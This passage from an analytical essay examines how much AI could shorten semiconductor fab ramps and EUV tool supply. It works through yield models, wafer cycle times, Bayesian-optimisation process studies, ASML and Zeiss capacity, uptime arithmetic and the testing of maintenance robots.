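The Shenzhen project also shows how a company might deliberately record practised skill. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them, earning a bonus when they succeed, while a separate camera films each desk. Reuters does not suggest that anyone is training AI on the films, but footage of attempts, mistakes and successes at the same task is close to what an AI would need to learn the movements. The films would not show how tightly each person gripped a part or turned a screw.

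Low and colleagues expect AI to help toolmakers with software first, because an EUV tool runs on millions of lines of code. Later systems might replace some experiments with simulations, run automated laboratories and learn more from each result. Low and colleagues still expect physical experiments to hold back much of the work, and they call the size of AI's effect a large source of uncertainty.

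The best evidence from fabs so far concerns diagnosis. Coleman expects AI to speed up the tracing of defects, which is more credible than the same claim from a company selling the software because Coleman has no wish to show that AI will transform chip production. But this is one person's view, and it concerns problems that leave traces in a fab's data. A harder test would be to give an AI an unfamiliar fault on a machine it had never monitored and compare its diagnosis time with an experienced engineer's.

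Samsung plans to test maintenance robots in 2027, which could provide some evidence about manual skill. Success at routine servicing would be encouraging but limited evidence, because Samsung can write down each step in advance. Repairs after an unexpected breakdown would show more about whether robots can acquire what technicians know by feel.

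## Yield learning: how many physical trials, and how long each takes

Even an AI that knew everything TSMC's engineers know would have to run wafers through each new fab to raise its yield. Engineers process some wafers, measure them, work out what went wrong, make a change and repeat. This ramp takes one to two years, by Wei's rule. How much AI could shorten it depends on how many of these cycles must be done in sequence and how long each one takes.

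### Why a few defects ruin so many chips

The yield model that showed why small chips helped Arizona's figures assumes that fatal defects land on a wafer at random. With D of them per square centimetre, a chip of area A catches A·D on average, and the share of chips that catch none is

Y = e^(−A·D).

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, as in the Arizona example, about 45 percent of 8-square-centimetre AI processors would work. At 0.5, each chip would have four defects on average, and only about 2 percent would work. A standard 30-centimetre wafer holds about 65 of these chips, so reducing the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of working chips per wafer from one to 29.

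Each time the defect density D halves, the new yield is the square root of the old one. Starting from 2 percent, three halvings raise the yield to about 14 percent, then 37, then 61. A fab making large chips can therefore remove half its defects and still discard about 86 percent of the chips it makes.

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the better of these two fabs can have only about 70 fatal defects on a whole wafer, or an average of one per layer if the process has 70 mask layers. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula implies, and designers add spare circuits so that some damaged chips still work. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how sensitive yield is to defects than for predicting a particular fab's yield.

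### Which defects better analysis could remove

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, divide the defects that ruin chips into those caused by unwanted particles and those caused by process steps that stray outside their physical limits. Particles cause most of what engineers call random defects. An AI could notice that particles increase after a certain machine is serviced, but someone would still have to clean the machine or fit a better part.

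Systematic defects recur for a reason, such as a film that is always too thin near the wafer's edge or a circuit shape that prints badly. Appleyard and colleagues find that these defects are a more serious problem in new processes, which engineers do not yet understand well. Analysis helps most with systematic defects, because the cause leaves a pattern and correcting it can prevent the defect on every later wafer. Fabs also produce far more data than people can read. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026) estimates that a lot of 25 wafers may now pass through 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps and generate 300 to 800 gigabytes of data. Fabs used to keep only samples or averages of such data.

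Stochastic defects come from random variation in the exposure. Light arrives as separate photons, and each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one from the older lithography machines, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons land on each square nanometre. If the light-sensitive film absorbs a fifth of them, a spot 5 nanometres square absorbs about 100, and that number varies by about 10 percent from spot to spot. A chip has billions of such spots, and in a few of them the count will be far enough off to leave a hole closed or join two wires.

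No analysis can predict where photon noise will cause defects. Doubling the dose would reduce the relative noise by about 30 percent, but each exposure would take about twice as long. AI could look for a better film or a pattern that tolerates more variation, and it could hold the process closer to its best settings. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* (2026) proposes software that detects slow drifts and corrects the settings as it goes. But for a given film, dose and pattern, photon noise causes a minimum number of defects that better diagnosis can't reduce.

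### How long one wafer takes

Fab managers usually measure cycle time in days per mask layer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reported that an average fab took 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best took 0.8. The article predates 7-nanometer production, which it forecast would need 80 to 85 layers with the lithography of the time. EUV tools have since replaced some groups of layers with a single exposure, so 70 layers is a reasonable round number for a leading-edge process.

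| Days per layer | Time for 70 layers | Full cycles per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56 days | 6.5 |
| 1.0 | 70 days | 5.2 |
| 1.5 | 105 days | 3.5 |
| 1.7 | 120 days | 3.0 |

The last row is calculated from a newer figure. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2-nanometer production. Engineers therefore see the full result of a change only three to six times a year, and somewhat less often allowing for planning and testing.

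SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* reports that fab cycle times have grown by 14.8 percent a year since 2020, a rate that would double them in five years. Leading-edge fabs do not seem to have slowed that much, since a cycle time of 120 days is within the 14 to 20 weeks that the Semiconductor Industry Association gave for advanced processes in 2021. Still, SEMI attributes the growth to more complex processes and tighter quality control, and neither is likely to go away.

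Wafers spend much of this time waiting. One reader of the Semiconductor Engineering article, who seemed to have inside knowledge of fabs, wrote that a good fab often aims to finish wafers in two to three times as long as a single wafer would need if it never waited. On that basis, processing would take 40 to 60 of the 120 days. Even that includes some waiting, because wafers travel in lots. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a lithography machine might need only one minute per wafer, but a robot might not be able to take the lot away for 45 minutes.

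Queues grow quickly as machines get busier. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and processing times are both random, the average time a wafer spends at a machine is the average processing time divided by the share of time the machine is idle. A wafer that needs an hour of processing spends, on average, two hours at a machine that is busy half the time and ten hours at one that is busy 90 percent of the time. Fabs do better than this because they schedule carefully, but wafers still wait longer when machines are busier. Michael Lercel of ASML said that a fab with little work could finish wafers in little more than their processing time. Its expensive tools would then stand idle much of the time.

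AI could shorten the queues by predicting delays and sending each wafer to the right machine. A company in a great hurry could also buy extra tools and keep them partly idle. Neither would speed up the processing steps themselves, such as growing a film, so cycle time can't fall below what a lone wafer needs on the machines unless engineers redesign the process to have fewer or quicker steps, as they have before. Lercel expected EUV to take at least a month off the cycle time at 7 nanometers, though his company was selling the machines.

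Fabs already let some wafers skip the queue. Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (2011), report that these "hot lots" go through about twice as fast as normal ones, and that a development team might get two of them a week along with five ordinary lots. Hot lots make other wafers wait longer, so a fab can prioritize only some of its lots.

Rapidus, a start-up building a 2-nanometer fab in Japan with IBM technology, is aiming for much shorter cycle times, which Van Gerven reports as 50 days for normal lots and 15 for hot ones. Fifteen days would be about five hours per layer and would allow 24 cycles a year. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, while other fabs use large batches for some steps. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that this lowers the output of some tools, raises costs and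 might even lengthen cycle times.

Rapidus has one encouraging result, which is that it started its first lot on June 16, 2025 and had working transistors by July 10. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* reports these dates but calls the interval 12 days, although it is 24. The fab was nearly empty, and engineers can test transistors before adding most of the wiring because transistors are at the bottom of a chip. Making finished chips in a full fab would be a much harder test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, the company plans to start mass production in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year and had still not published a yield figure.

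Slow cycles can delay a whole project. Appleyard and colleagues followed a memory maker, under the pseudonym "Supreme Technologies", that expected to have a new process running in its development fab within two years and needed about three. The fab had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to wait for them, and the team thought long cycle times were a major obstacle. The project also took longer because about 90 percent of the process steps were new, compared with a usual 50 to 55 percent, and because managers changed the team and the design along the way.

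### Getting an answer before the wafer is finished

Engineers rarely have to wait for a finished chip to learn something. Bohn and Lapré describe a process with 30 layers, each taking two days, in which engineers suspect that layer 10 is making chips slow. They could take a lot that has already been through nine layers, which saves 18 days over starting a new one, then give 14 wafers the new treatment and process the other 10 as usual. Finishing the wafers and testing the chips would take another 42 days, but if the engineers can measure the effect right after layer 10, they have an answer in a few days.

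The quicker test is also more precise, because each of the 20 additional layers would add variation. But it works only if engineers know what to measure at layer 10 and are right that the change won't cause problems later. Engineers still have to check the finished chips from the first production lots that use the new treatment.

AI could make more of these partial trials possible by learning which early measurements predict final yield. Engineers have time to measure only a few wafers, but virtual metrology software can use a tool's sensor readings to estimate, for example, the depth of a hole on every wafer. This requires the right sensors, and specialised data, such as those about the plasma in an etching tool, are often unavailable.

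Engineers also run many trials at once. Bohn and Lapré estimate that a single fab could have 50 experiments in progress. Parallel trials are good for comparing known options, such as ten gas pressures. They help less when the result of one trial determines the next, as when fixing one fault reveals another it had masked.

Random variation also limits what engineers can learn from a small trial. In a fab making 8-square-centimetre chips at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a change that removed 5 percent of the defects would raise yield from 44.9 to 46.8 percent. If chips fail independently, engineers would need about 90 wafers with the change and 90 without it to distinguish that improvement from chance. If the change removed a quarter of the defects, they would need only three or four of each. Yield figures from four finished wafers contain too little information for even a better analyst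 to detect the smaller effect, though such an analyst might find a measurement closer to the cause.

Ordinary production also supplies data, and AI could search all of it with little effort. It might find, for example, that wafers from one etching tool fail more often. Bohn and Lapré point out that such patterns can mislead when two things change together, and cannot show the effect of a change nobody has tried. AI would still need experiments in both cases.

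### How many cycles a ramp needs

Trials that run side by side do not add to the calendar, but those that depend on earlier results do. A ramp therefore takes roughly

number of cycles in sequence × (processing + waiting + measurement and analysis).

With a 120-day cycle, Wei's one to two years equals three to six full cycles in a row. Real ramps are less orderly, since new lots start every week and many trials cover only part of the process, but the formula still shows how much each kind of improvement would help. The table starts from the slower ramp and leaves out analysis time, which AI could cut to almost nothing.

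| Assumption | Cycles in sequence | Days per cycle | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower ramp today | 6 | 120 | 24 months |
| AI halves the number of cycles | 3 | 120 | 12 months |
| Cycle time falls to Rapidus's normal target | 6 | 50 | 10 months |
| Both | 3 | 50 | 5 months |
| Three cycles at Rapidus's hot-lot target | 3 | 15 | 6 weeks |

A six-week ramp is not realistic, because a fab could not install and qualify its remaining tools in that time. A five-month ramp seems possible if Rapidus's target can be met at full scale. That ramp would cut the lead time by about a year and a half, but the fab would still take two to three years to build.

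To halve the number of cycles, AI would have to remove a larger share of the remaining defects in each one. If every cycle removes a share f, a starting density D₀ falls to D₀(1 − f)^N after N cycles. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 defects per square centimetre in six cycles requires removing about 24 percent each time, and doing it in three requires about 42 percent. That does not seem to require superhuman ability, although the last defects are usually harder to remove than the early ones.

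Studies of fabs suggest that the number of cycles depends a great deal on how well people experiment. Bohn and Lapré found that at one chip company, some products needed more than 200 units of production to gain ten points of yield, while others needed fewer than ten (they disguised the units). Differences between the products may explain part of the gap, but Bohn and Lapré also mention better systems for observing and experimenting, knowledge carried over from other products, and more resources for experiments.

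*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) also finds that yield rises because of deliberate work to improve it, not simply because a fab has made more wafers. It adds that a new process slows learning on older ones by drawing engineers away from them. This supports the modelers, since AI could supply as much engineering attention as every process needed. However, the engineers in these studies also had wafers and machines to experiment with, and a thousand AI engineers sharing one test line would soon have to wait for results.

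### Engineers against algorithms

Developing a process means searching a huge number of possible settings. The chip analyst Dylan Patel described it in a 2024 interview as turning knobs on every tool in sequence, guided by "a lot of intuition". He thought AI could change the industry but said there was not yet much of it in manufacturing.

The best-known test of whether algorithms could take over this search is *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which describes a game run at the toolmaker Lam Research. Players used a simulated machine to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They could change 11 settings, such as gas flows and temperature, and had to meet targets for six results, including the width of the hole and the speed of etching. Each attempt cost a notional $1,000, and each batch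 of attempts another $1,000, which was close to the real cost of wafers, measurements and tool time. A random guess had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the targets.

Three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three people with no relevant experience played. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, and senior engineers generally spent about half as much as juniors for the same progress. All the engineers improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six results right at once.

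They competed against three versions of Bayesian optimisation. This kind of algorithm builds a statistical model of how settings affect results, estimates the model's uncertainty, and uses both to choose the next settings to try. Kanarik and colleagues ran each version 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. They let one losing run continue until it succeeded, at a cost of $739,000.

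The algorithms did much better when the expert started the search and narrowed the range of settings. When the expert handed over at the right point, the best algorithm finished for a median total of $52,000, half what the expert spent working alone. The algorithm did poorly if the expert handed over before narrowing the range enough, but waiting too long wasted money on the slow final stage, where people did worst.

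The result was representative of 2023, but it is weak evidence about AI that starts with an engineer's knowledge. These algorithms knew no chemistry and could not use the pictures of the etched hole. They also began with 32 random attempts, which cost almost a third of the expert's whole budget. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with built-in knowledge could take over earlier. Current AI models have read much of the published work on plasma etching, so they would not have to begin with random attempts.

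The game also measured cost but not time. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, while the engineers tried four on average. For $10,000, an algorithm could therefore run five rounds in sequence and an engineer two. In a fab where each round took weeks, the algorithms could have taken longer than the engineers despite spending less.

Later work has moved some of this onto real machines. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), Leeftink, Doll and colleagues let an algorithm tune an industrial laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. This algorithm also had 11 settings to choose. Adapting the laser to a new product often takes experts two to four weeks. The algorithm used quick optical measurements to explore and saved the slow test, bending chips until they broke, for promising settings. On real product wafers,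 its chips were as strong as the experts' and it cut 34 percent faster, with only a technician to operate the machine. An expert then adjusted the result by hand and made it faster still.

Laser dicing is a favourable case because the result is visible soon after the cut, and there are not hundreds of later steps that could spoil it. Still, it shows that an algorithm can now match experts on a real production machine without human guidance, which the 2023 algorithms almost never did in simulation.

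Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) also study etching in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*. They train a rough model of the machine on existing data, then a second model that works backwards from the desired hole to the settings that should produce it. The second model proposes settings, then corrects itself using the difference between the machine's result and the target. It needed five rounds, far fewer than Bayesian optimisation or human experts. The machine was probably a simulator, and the five rounds do not include the data used to train the rough model. A company would have such data for a tool it has used for years but not for a new one.

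Each of the three studies covers a single step. A fab needs more than a thousand steps to work together, and no one has yet shown that any of these methods can shorten a whole ramp.

### How accurate a simulation has to be

If AI could simulate a whole fab, it could in principle do without trial wafers. The Samsung engineer who expects advanced-chip output to grow by only 17 or 18 percent a year argues that such a simulation is practically impossible. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, some faults appear only in volume production, and nobody can simulate a kind of defect that hasn't been discovered yet.

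These are good reasons to doubt that simulation could replace every trial, but replacing some of them is much easier. If engineers have many ideas for fixing a fault and one in ten would work, testing them one at a time takes ten trials on average. Suppose a model can predict whether each idea will work and is right four times out of five. If the engineers test only the ideas it predicts will work, 31 percent will succeed, and they will need about three trials on average, roughly two-thirds fewer.

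Removing all physical trials would take a much more accurate model than removing some, because small errors add up over a thousand steps in a model just as they do on a wafer. To have a 90 percent chance of getting the whole process right, the model would have to get each step right 99.99 percent of the time.

Rough knowledge also helped in Kanarik and colleagues' game, but it was not enough to find the target. When the expert narrowed the range of settings, the chance that a random attempt would succeed rose from 0.003 to 0.27 percent, which cut the expected number of random attempts from about 33,000 to 370. Close to the target, however, many settings interact and small errors matter. Their simulator had a similar weakness. It reproduced the trends in real etching data, but a talk abstract, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes such synthetic data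 as useful although "not precisely predictive".

A model with systematic errors can slow learning. Bohn and Lapré report that at the steel-wire maker Bekaert, results from a central laboratory slowed learning in the factories on average, because the laboratory was too unlike full-scale production. A simulated fab could have the same effect if it left out a factor such as the humidity that Intel's engineers had to match in Arizona. AI would have to keep checking the model's predictions against real wafers and trust the model only where the two agreed.

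Finding rare faults depends more on the number of wafers run than on time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one wafer in a thousand, a fab has to run about 3,000 wafers. Rapidus plans an initial rate of roughly 6,000 wafers a month, so it would start 3,000 in two weeks and see the results one cycle later. A development line that runs a few lots a week would need most of a year to start as many.

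Even with a very good simulation, a new fab would need at least two full cycles, one to show how its machines differ from the model and one to confirm that the corrections work. Forethought's researchers guess that a superintelligence would learn ten times as much from each experiment. If so, it might need only those two cycles, but a ramp would still take eight months at 120 days per cycle, or a little over three months at 50 days per cycle.

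## Tool supply and equipment reliability

A fab can't benefit from a short ramp until its machines arrive. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit on AI computing as early as 2028 or 2029, because shortages last longest where expansion takes longest. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, so companies can fix a shortage of data centres long before a shortage of fabs or their machines.

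### Inside an EUV tool

The main parts of an EUV tool are a light source, a set of mirrors, and two moving stages that carry the mask and the wafer. Cymer, which ASML owns, makes the source in San Diego. The mask stage (or reticle stage) comes from Connecticut and the wafer stage from Europe, where Zeiss makes the most important mirrors.

The source produces light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin. As Patel describes it, one pulse expands the drop, a second shapes it, and a third heats it until it gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines used lenses. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent would be left after ten reflections. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, and the mirrors have to reflect as much light as possible.

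Each tool has about 18 of these mirrors, coated with many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Patel, speaking from memory, named ruthenium instead of silicon. A flaw in a layer or a slight error in the curve can ruin the mirror. At ASML's current output the industry needs about 1,200 mirrors a year, which is very few for a production line, and Patel calls the work "quite artisanal".

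The stages are difficult to make because they have to be fast and accurate. The tool prints a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres by sweeping the mask and the wafer in opposite directions, then moves to the next one. A wafer has room for roughly 80 rectangles, so at 75 wafers an hour the tool has about 0.6 seconds for each. Patel puts the acceleration at about nine times that of gravity. Yet each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, the width of a dozen silicon atoms. The parts' errors add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

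ASML in effect builds every tool twice. It first assembles and tests each one in the Netherlands, because four parts that each work well may still not work together. The tool is too large to ship whole, so crews take it apart, send it to the customer on many planes, and then rebuild and retest it. By Coleman's figures, assembly takes four or five months, and the work at the fab adds another three or four.

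ASML can assemble many tools at once, so a long assembly time doesn't by itself limit output. At 65 tools a year and four and a half months each, about 24 are in assembly at a time. To make 275 a year, ASML would need room for about 100, or a way to assemble each tool four times as fast. The same is true of mirrors, which take months to produce. Zeiss could make four times as many without making each one faster if it had four times the polishing equipment, measuring instruments and trained people.

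Trained people may be the hardest to find. Patel says ASML and Zeiss have few specialists and nobody can train replacements quickly. The two companies also need parts from more than ten thousand others, by Patel's count, which apparently includes their suppliers' own suppliers. A shortage at any of them could delay a finished tool.

### Three and a half tools per gigawatt

People in the AI industry usually measure computing capacity by the electricity it uses. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In March 2026, Patel calculated how many EUV tools it takes to make a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's Rubin chips in a year.

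Patel estimates that these chips require about 55,000 wafers made on a 3-nanometer process, 6,000 on a 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, for 1.1 million exposures in all. The other wafers need fewer exposures each and bring the total to about 2 million. A memory wafer needs a little under five, if Patel's total is right, but there are so many memory wafers that they account for about 40 percent of all exposures.

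One tool that exposes 75 wafers an hour and works 90 percent of the time makes

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds up to three and a half. These tools cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished data centre. They can also supply another gigawatt the next year and the year after that.

The world had 250 to 300 EUV tools at the time, enough to make 71 to 86 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Patel expects about 700 tools by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that. EUV supply would therefore limit what all companies could do together, but it would not stop any single company's plans.

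Patel's result depends heavily on the assumed speed of the tools, as the following variations show.

| Assumptions | Tools per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Patel's: 75 wafers an hour, 90% uptime | 3.4 |
| Uptime of 100% | 3.0 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 2.5 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 1.7 |
| Patel's, but wafers are ready only 80% of the time the tool is working | 4.2 |

Patel deliberately left out considerable improvements in the tools. ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would allow shorter exposures. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July that 30 percent more tools in 2027 will add about 45 percent more wafer capacity (transcript in Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Each new tool would then have about 12 percent more capacity than one delivered in 2026. Chip designers are also improving their products, so newer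 chips can do more computing per gigawatt.

Fabs could also make AI chips on older processes. Patel's interviewer suggested using 7-nanometer chips, which Chinese companies already make without EUV tools. Patel replied that performance would fall by more than the difference in calculating speed. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, and data move at tens of terabytes a second within a chip but only about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips. A chip with larger transistors can do less of the work, so more data have to move between chips.

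Patel gave the example of a roughly 20-fold performance gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips when they run the same models at a certain speed. But he acknowledged that both generations use the same process technology, so the gap comes from design and networking. Engineers could apply some of those improvements to 7-nanometer chips. Patel accepted that companies might do this if they needed computing badly enough, and in the modelers' scenarios they would. The chips would use more electricity, and their makers would still need more of ASML's older machines.

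### How fast the stock of tools is growing

When Patel made his calculation, he expected ASML to produce about 70 EUV tools in 2026. That would add 23 to 28 percent to the existing stock of 250 to 300. At 25 percent growth a year, the stock would double in about three years. To double it in one year, ASML would have to make about 275 tools, four times its current output, and to double it again the following year, 550.

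ASML's plans are now more ambitious than Patel expected. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV tools. It planned to increase that by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and was investigating another 30 percent increase for 2028, which would bring it to 110. Patel had expected even a very aggressive expansion to bring ASML to only a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

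In October, ASML said that even these two increases would not fully meet customer demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The company is looking for ways to go beyond the second 30 percent (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers have expressed interest in ordering equipment for 2029 and 2030.

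The table below starts from 275 tools at the beginning of 2026 and assumes none retire. It extends the 30 percent growth to 2030, two years past anything ASML has discussed, and compares it with a hypothetical case in which ASML doubles its output every year from 2027.

| Year | Tools made, 30% growth | Stock at year end | Growth of stock | Tools made, yearly doubling | Stock at year end | Growth of stock |
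|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% | 130 | 470 | 38% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% | 260 | 730 | 55% |
| 2029 | 143 | 678 | 27% | 520 | 1,250 | 71% |
| 2030 | 186 | 864 | 27% | 1,040 | 2,290 | 83% |

In the long run, the number of ASML tools in use grows at the same rate as ASML's output. If that output keeps growing 30 percent a year, the number in use will eventually double about every 2.6 years. Even if ASML doubled its output every year, it would take more than four years for the number in use to come close to doubling annually, because so many tools are already in use. A modeler who expects fab capacity to double every year soon after AI becomes capable therefore has to assume either that ASML's output suddenly quadruples or that fabs find a way to need far fewer EUV exposures.

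Still, ASML is growing EUV capacity by 25 percent a year without AGI, faster than the 17 or 18 percent a year that Coleman expects for advanced chips with AGI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newest memory and logic processes use more EUV layers. Part of the extra capacity goes into more exposures per wafer, so the number of wafers grows more slowly than the number of tools. But if toolmakers can sustain this pace, Coleman's baseline of 14 percent is probably too low.

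### Whether suppliers can't expand or haven't tried

Patel gives two explanations for slow growth in tool supply. The supply chain is so complex that it responds slowly even when companies want it to, and most of the companies in it haven't tried to expand very fast because they doubt the demand will last. Only the complexity is evidence of a physical limit, because the doubt could disappear as soon as customers made firm enough commitments.

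Suppliers have good reason to be cautious, since the chip industry has been through many booms and busts. A company that builds a factory for 200 tools a year and gets orders for 100 may not survive. Patel says this caution accumulates along the supply chain. AI companies ask for a certain amount of computing, Nvidia plans for a little less, and the firms further down plan for less again, some for only half. If five companies in a row each cut the forecast by a tenth, the last would prepare for only 59 percent of the original demand.

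This has already happened with immersion machines, the older lithography tools. Statementdog reports Dassen as saying that in 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers ended up wanting. Shipments were weak in the first half of 2026 as a result, and ASML expected to make up much of the difference in the second half. ASML's low forecast had led to a physical shortage, because Zeiss hadn't prepared to make enough optics.

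ASML's recent plans for EUV tools also suggest that doubt about demand explains much of the slow growth. Once customers raised their forecasts, ASML found ways to make up to 110 tools a year. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors that both 30 percent increases would fit into existing cleanrooms if the company used the space better. Dassen added that ASML was preparing for 110 before it had orders for that many. A company at its physical limit could not have raised its plans so much so quickly.

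Further growth may be harder. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) describes Zeiss as a critical constraint. *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026) reports that, according to ASML's annual report for 2025, Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography tools ASML can make. Zeiss is expanding, but its first new building in Oberkochen opened four years after construction began on the site. If the next one takes as long, a decision made now would not produce more mirrors until about 2031. However, this estimate is based on one company's construction time under ordinary conditions, so it may be a poor guide to how long the work would take if customers paid Zeiss to hurry.

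Buyers could easily afford to pay more, since doubling the price of ASML's tools would raise the cost of a gigawatt data centre by only about 2.4 percent. ASML could use the extra money to pay suppliers for factories that might stand empty, which would remove the suppliers' reason for caution. Patel says that ASML has never raised prices by more than its tools improved. Dassen said in July that the shortage gives the company more freedom on pricing, though long order times delay the effect.

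Nobody will know how fast suppliers could grow until somebody offers them that kind of guarantee. ASML's planned growth of 30 percent a year is better understood as a minimum, which ordinary engineers expect to reach with existing buildings. Shulman's argument about mass production suggests the maximum is much higher, though a fourfold increase in one year would leave suppliers almost no time to build new production lines. AI could help by designing the lines and guiding new workers through jobs that only a few specialists can do now, but it would help less with the wait for new polishing machines.

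### What better uptime is worth

Once a fab has its tools, it has to keep them running. Uptime is the share of hours in which a machine is fit to work. Patel's 90 percent means that an EUV tool is out of action for about 880 hours a year, or five weeks, including planned servicing. If failures caused all of this, uptime would equal

time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time),

with both times as averages. A tool that runs for 90 hours and then needs a 10-hour repair has 90 percent uptime, and so does one that runs for 900 hours and needs 100 hours of repair. Long stoppages are usually worse for a fab, since wafers pile up in front of the machine for four days instead of a few hours.

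Better maintenance could not increase the output of EUV tools much. A tool that never stopped would expose only 11 percent more wafers than one with 90 percent uptime, and at the current rate of growth new tools add that much capacity in less than six months. AI that halved the downtime, by predicting failures and finding faults sooner, would add a little under 6 percent. Making the tools faster offers larger gains. ASML (2026) already sells upgrades that raise the output of installed machines, and many are mainly software, so installing them causes little downtime. Servicing and upgrades together brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter, according to Nordqvist.

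Reliability makes a bigger difference during the ramp, when a fab may have only one machine of each kind. If a wafer has to visit 20 kinds of machine, each with 90 percent uptime and failing independently, all 20 will be working at once only 12 percent of the time. With a second machine of each kind, at least one of every kind would be working 82 percent of the time. Raising uptime to 99 percent would achieve the same with no extra machines. So AI that improved reliability could let a new fab run trial wafers steadily while still waiting for much of its equipment.

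New kinds of machines tend to be unreliable. Patel recalls that ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s, but the tools took another five to seven years to become accurate and reliable enough for mass production. Suppliers could have similar problems on a smaller scale if they expanded very quickly with new staff and production lines. If ASML quadrupled its output but the new tools had an uptime of 70 percent, they would provide only about 3.1 times as many exposures.

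### When a fab can trust a robot

Coleman's example of a robot that picks the wrong seal shows why fabs are slow to let new workers, whether people or robots, touch their machines. Even a mistake with a seal that may cost very little can lead to expensive lost production. On Patel's figures, 2 million exposures support a $50 billion data centre, which is $25,000 per exposure, or $1.9 million for every hour one tool works. A mistake that stopped an EUV tool for a week would hold up about $300 million worth of data centre, nearly the price of the tool, assuming the industry has no spare EUV capacity. The fab itself would lose much less, because its wafers are only part of what goes into a data centre. A slow leak could be worse than a stoppage, because a tool could contaminate nearly 5,000 wafers in three days before anyone noticed.

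The rarer a robot's mistakes have to be, the longer it takes to show that it is reliable enough. If a robot completes n jobs without an error, its owner can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A fab with 1,200 tools that each need some kind of service every week performs about 62,000 services a year. A robot that made one damaging mistake per thousand services would cause more than one a week. To keep the number below one a year, the fab would need an error rate of about one in 100,000, and showing this directly would take 300,000 services without a mistake. That would take 82 years on ten practice machines, each serviced once a day.

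No fab would test a robot that way, because checks can catch many mistakes before they do harm. A scanner can read the number on a part, and technicians can test a seal for leaks before restarting the machine. If the robot errs once in a thousand services and the checks catch 99 errors out of 100, an error gets through in only about one service in 100,000. The fab could establish the robot's error rate with about 3,000 flawless services, which would take ten months on the same ten machines, and test the checks with about 300 deliberate mistakes. This works only if the robot and the checks don't tend to fail for the same reason, as they might if one AI model controlled both.

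Ten months is consistent with Samsung's plan to spend 2027 testing maintenance robots before using them in its fabs. Routine service is the easiest job to test because technicians can repeat it on a practice machine as often as they like. They can't rehearse an unexpected breakdown 3,000 times, so people will probably handle breakdowns for longer.

Modelers would reply that reliability improves with capability. A more capable AI would be more likely to notice that a seal looked wrong, and to stop and ask when it was unsure. This adds to Binder's case that general AI could control robots skilfully. These are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes, but a fab's owner would still want proof before risking a machine worth more than $300 million, and getting it would take physical trials. Greater intelligence also doesn't directly fix a worn gear in the robot's wrist. If every robot ran the same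 software, one hidden flaw could damage hundreds of machines in the same week, so a careful company would introduce robots at one fab first and wait before using them at others.

Once tests had shown that a robot could service a particular model of tool, though, a company could use copies of the robot and its software in every fab that had that tool. The year of testing would delay the start of automated maintenance without adding a year to each later project. Toolmakers that changed their designs often would lose some of this advantage, because the robots would need new tests for every part of the work that had changed.

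## What real fab projects show about speed

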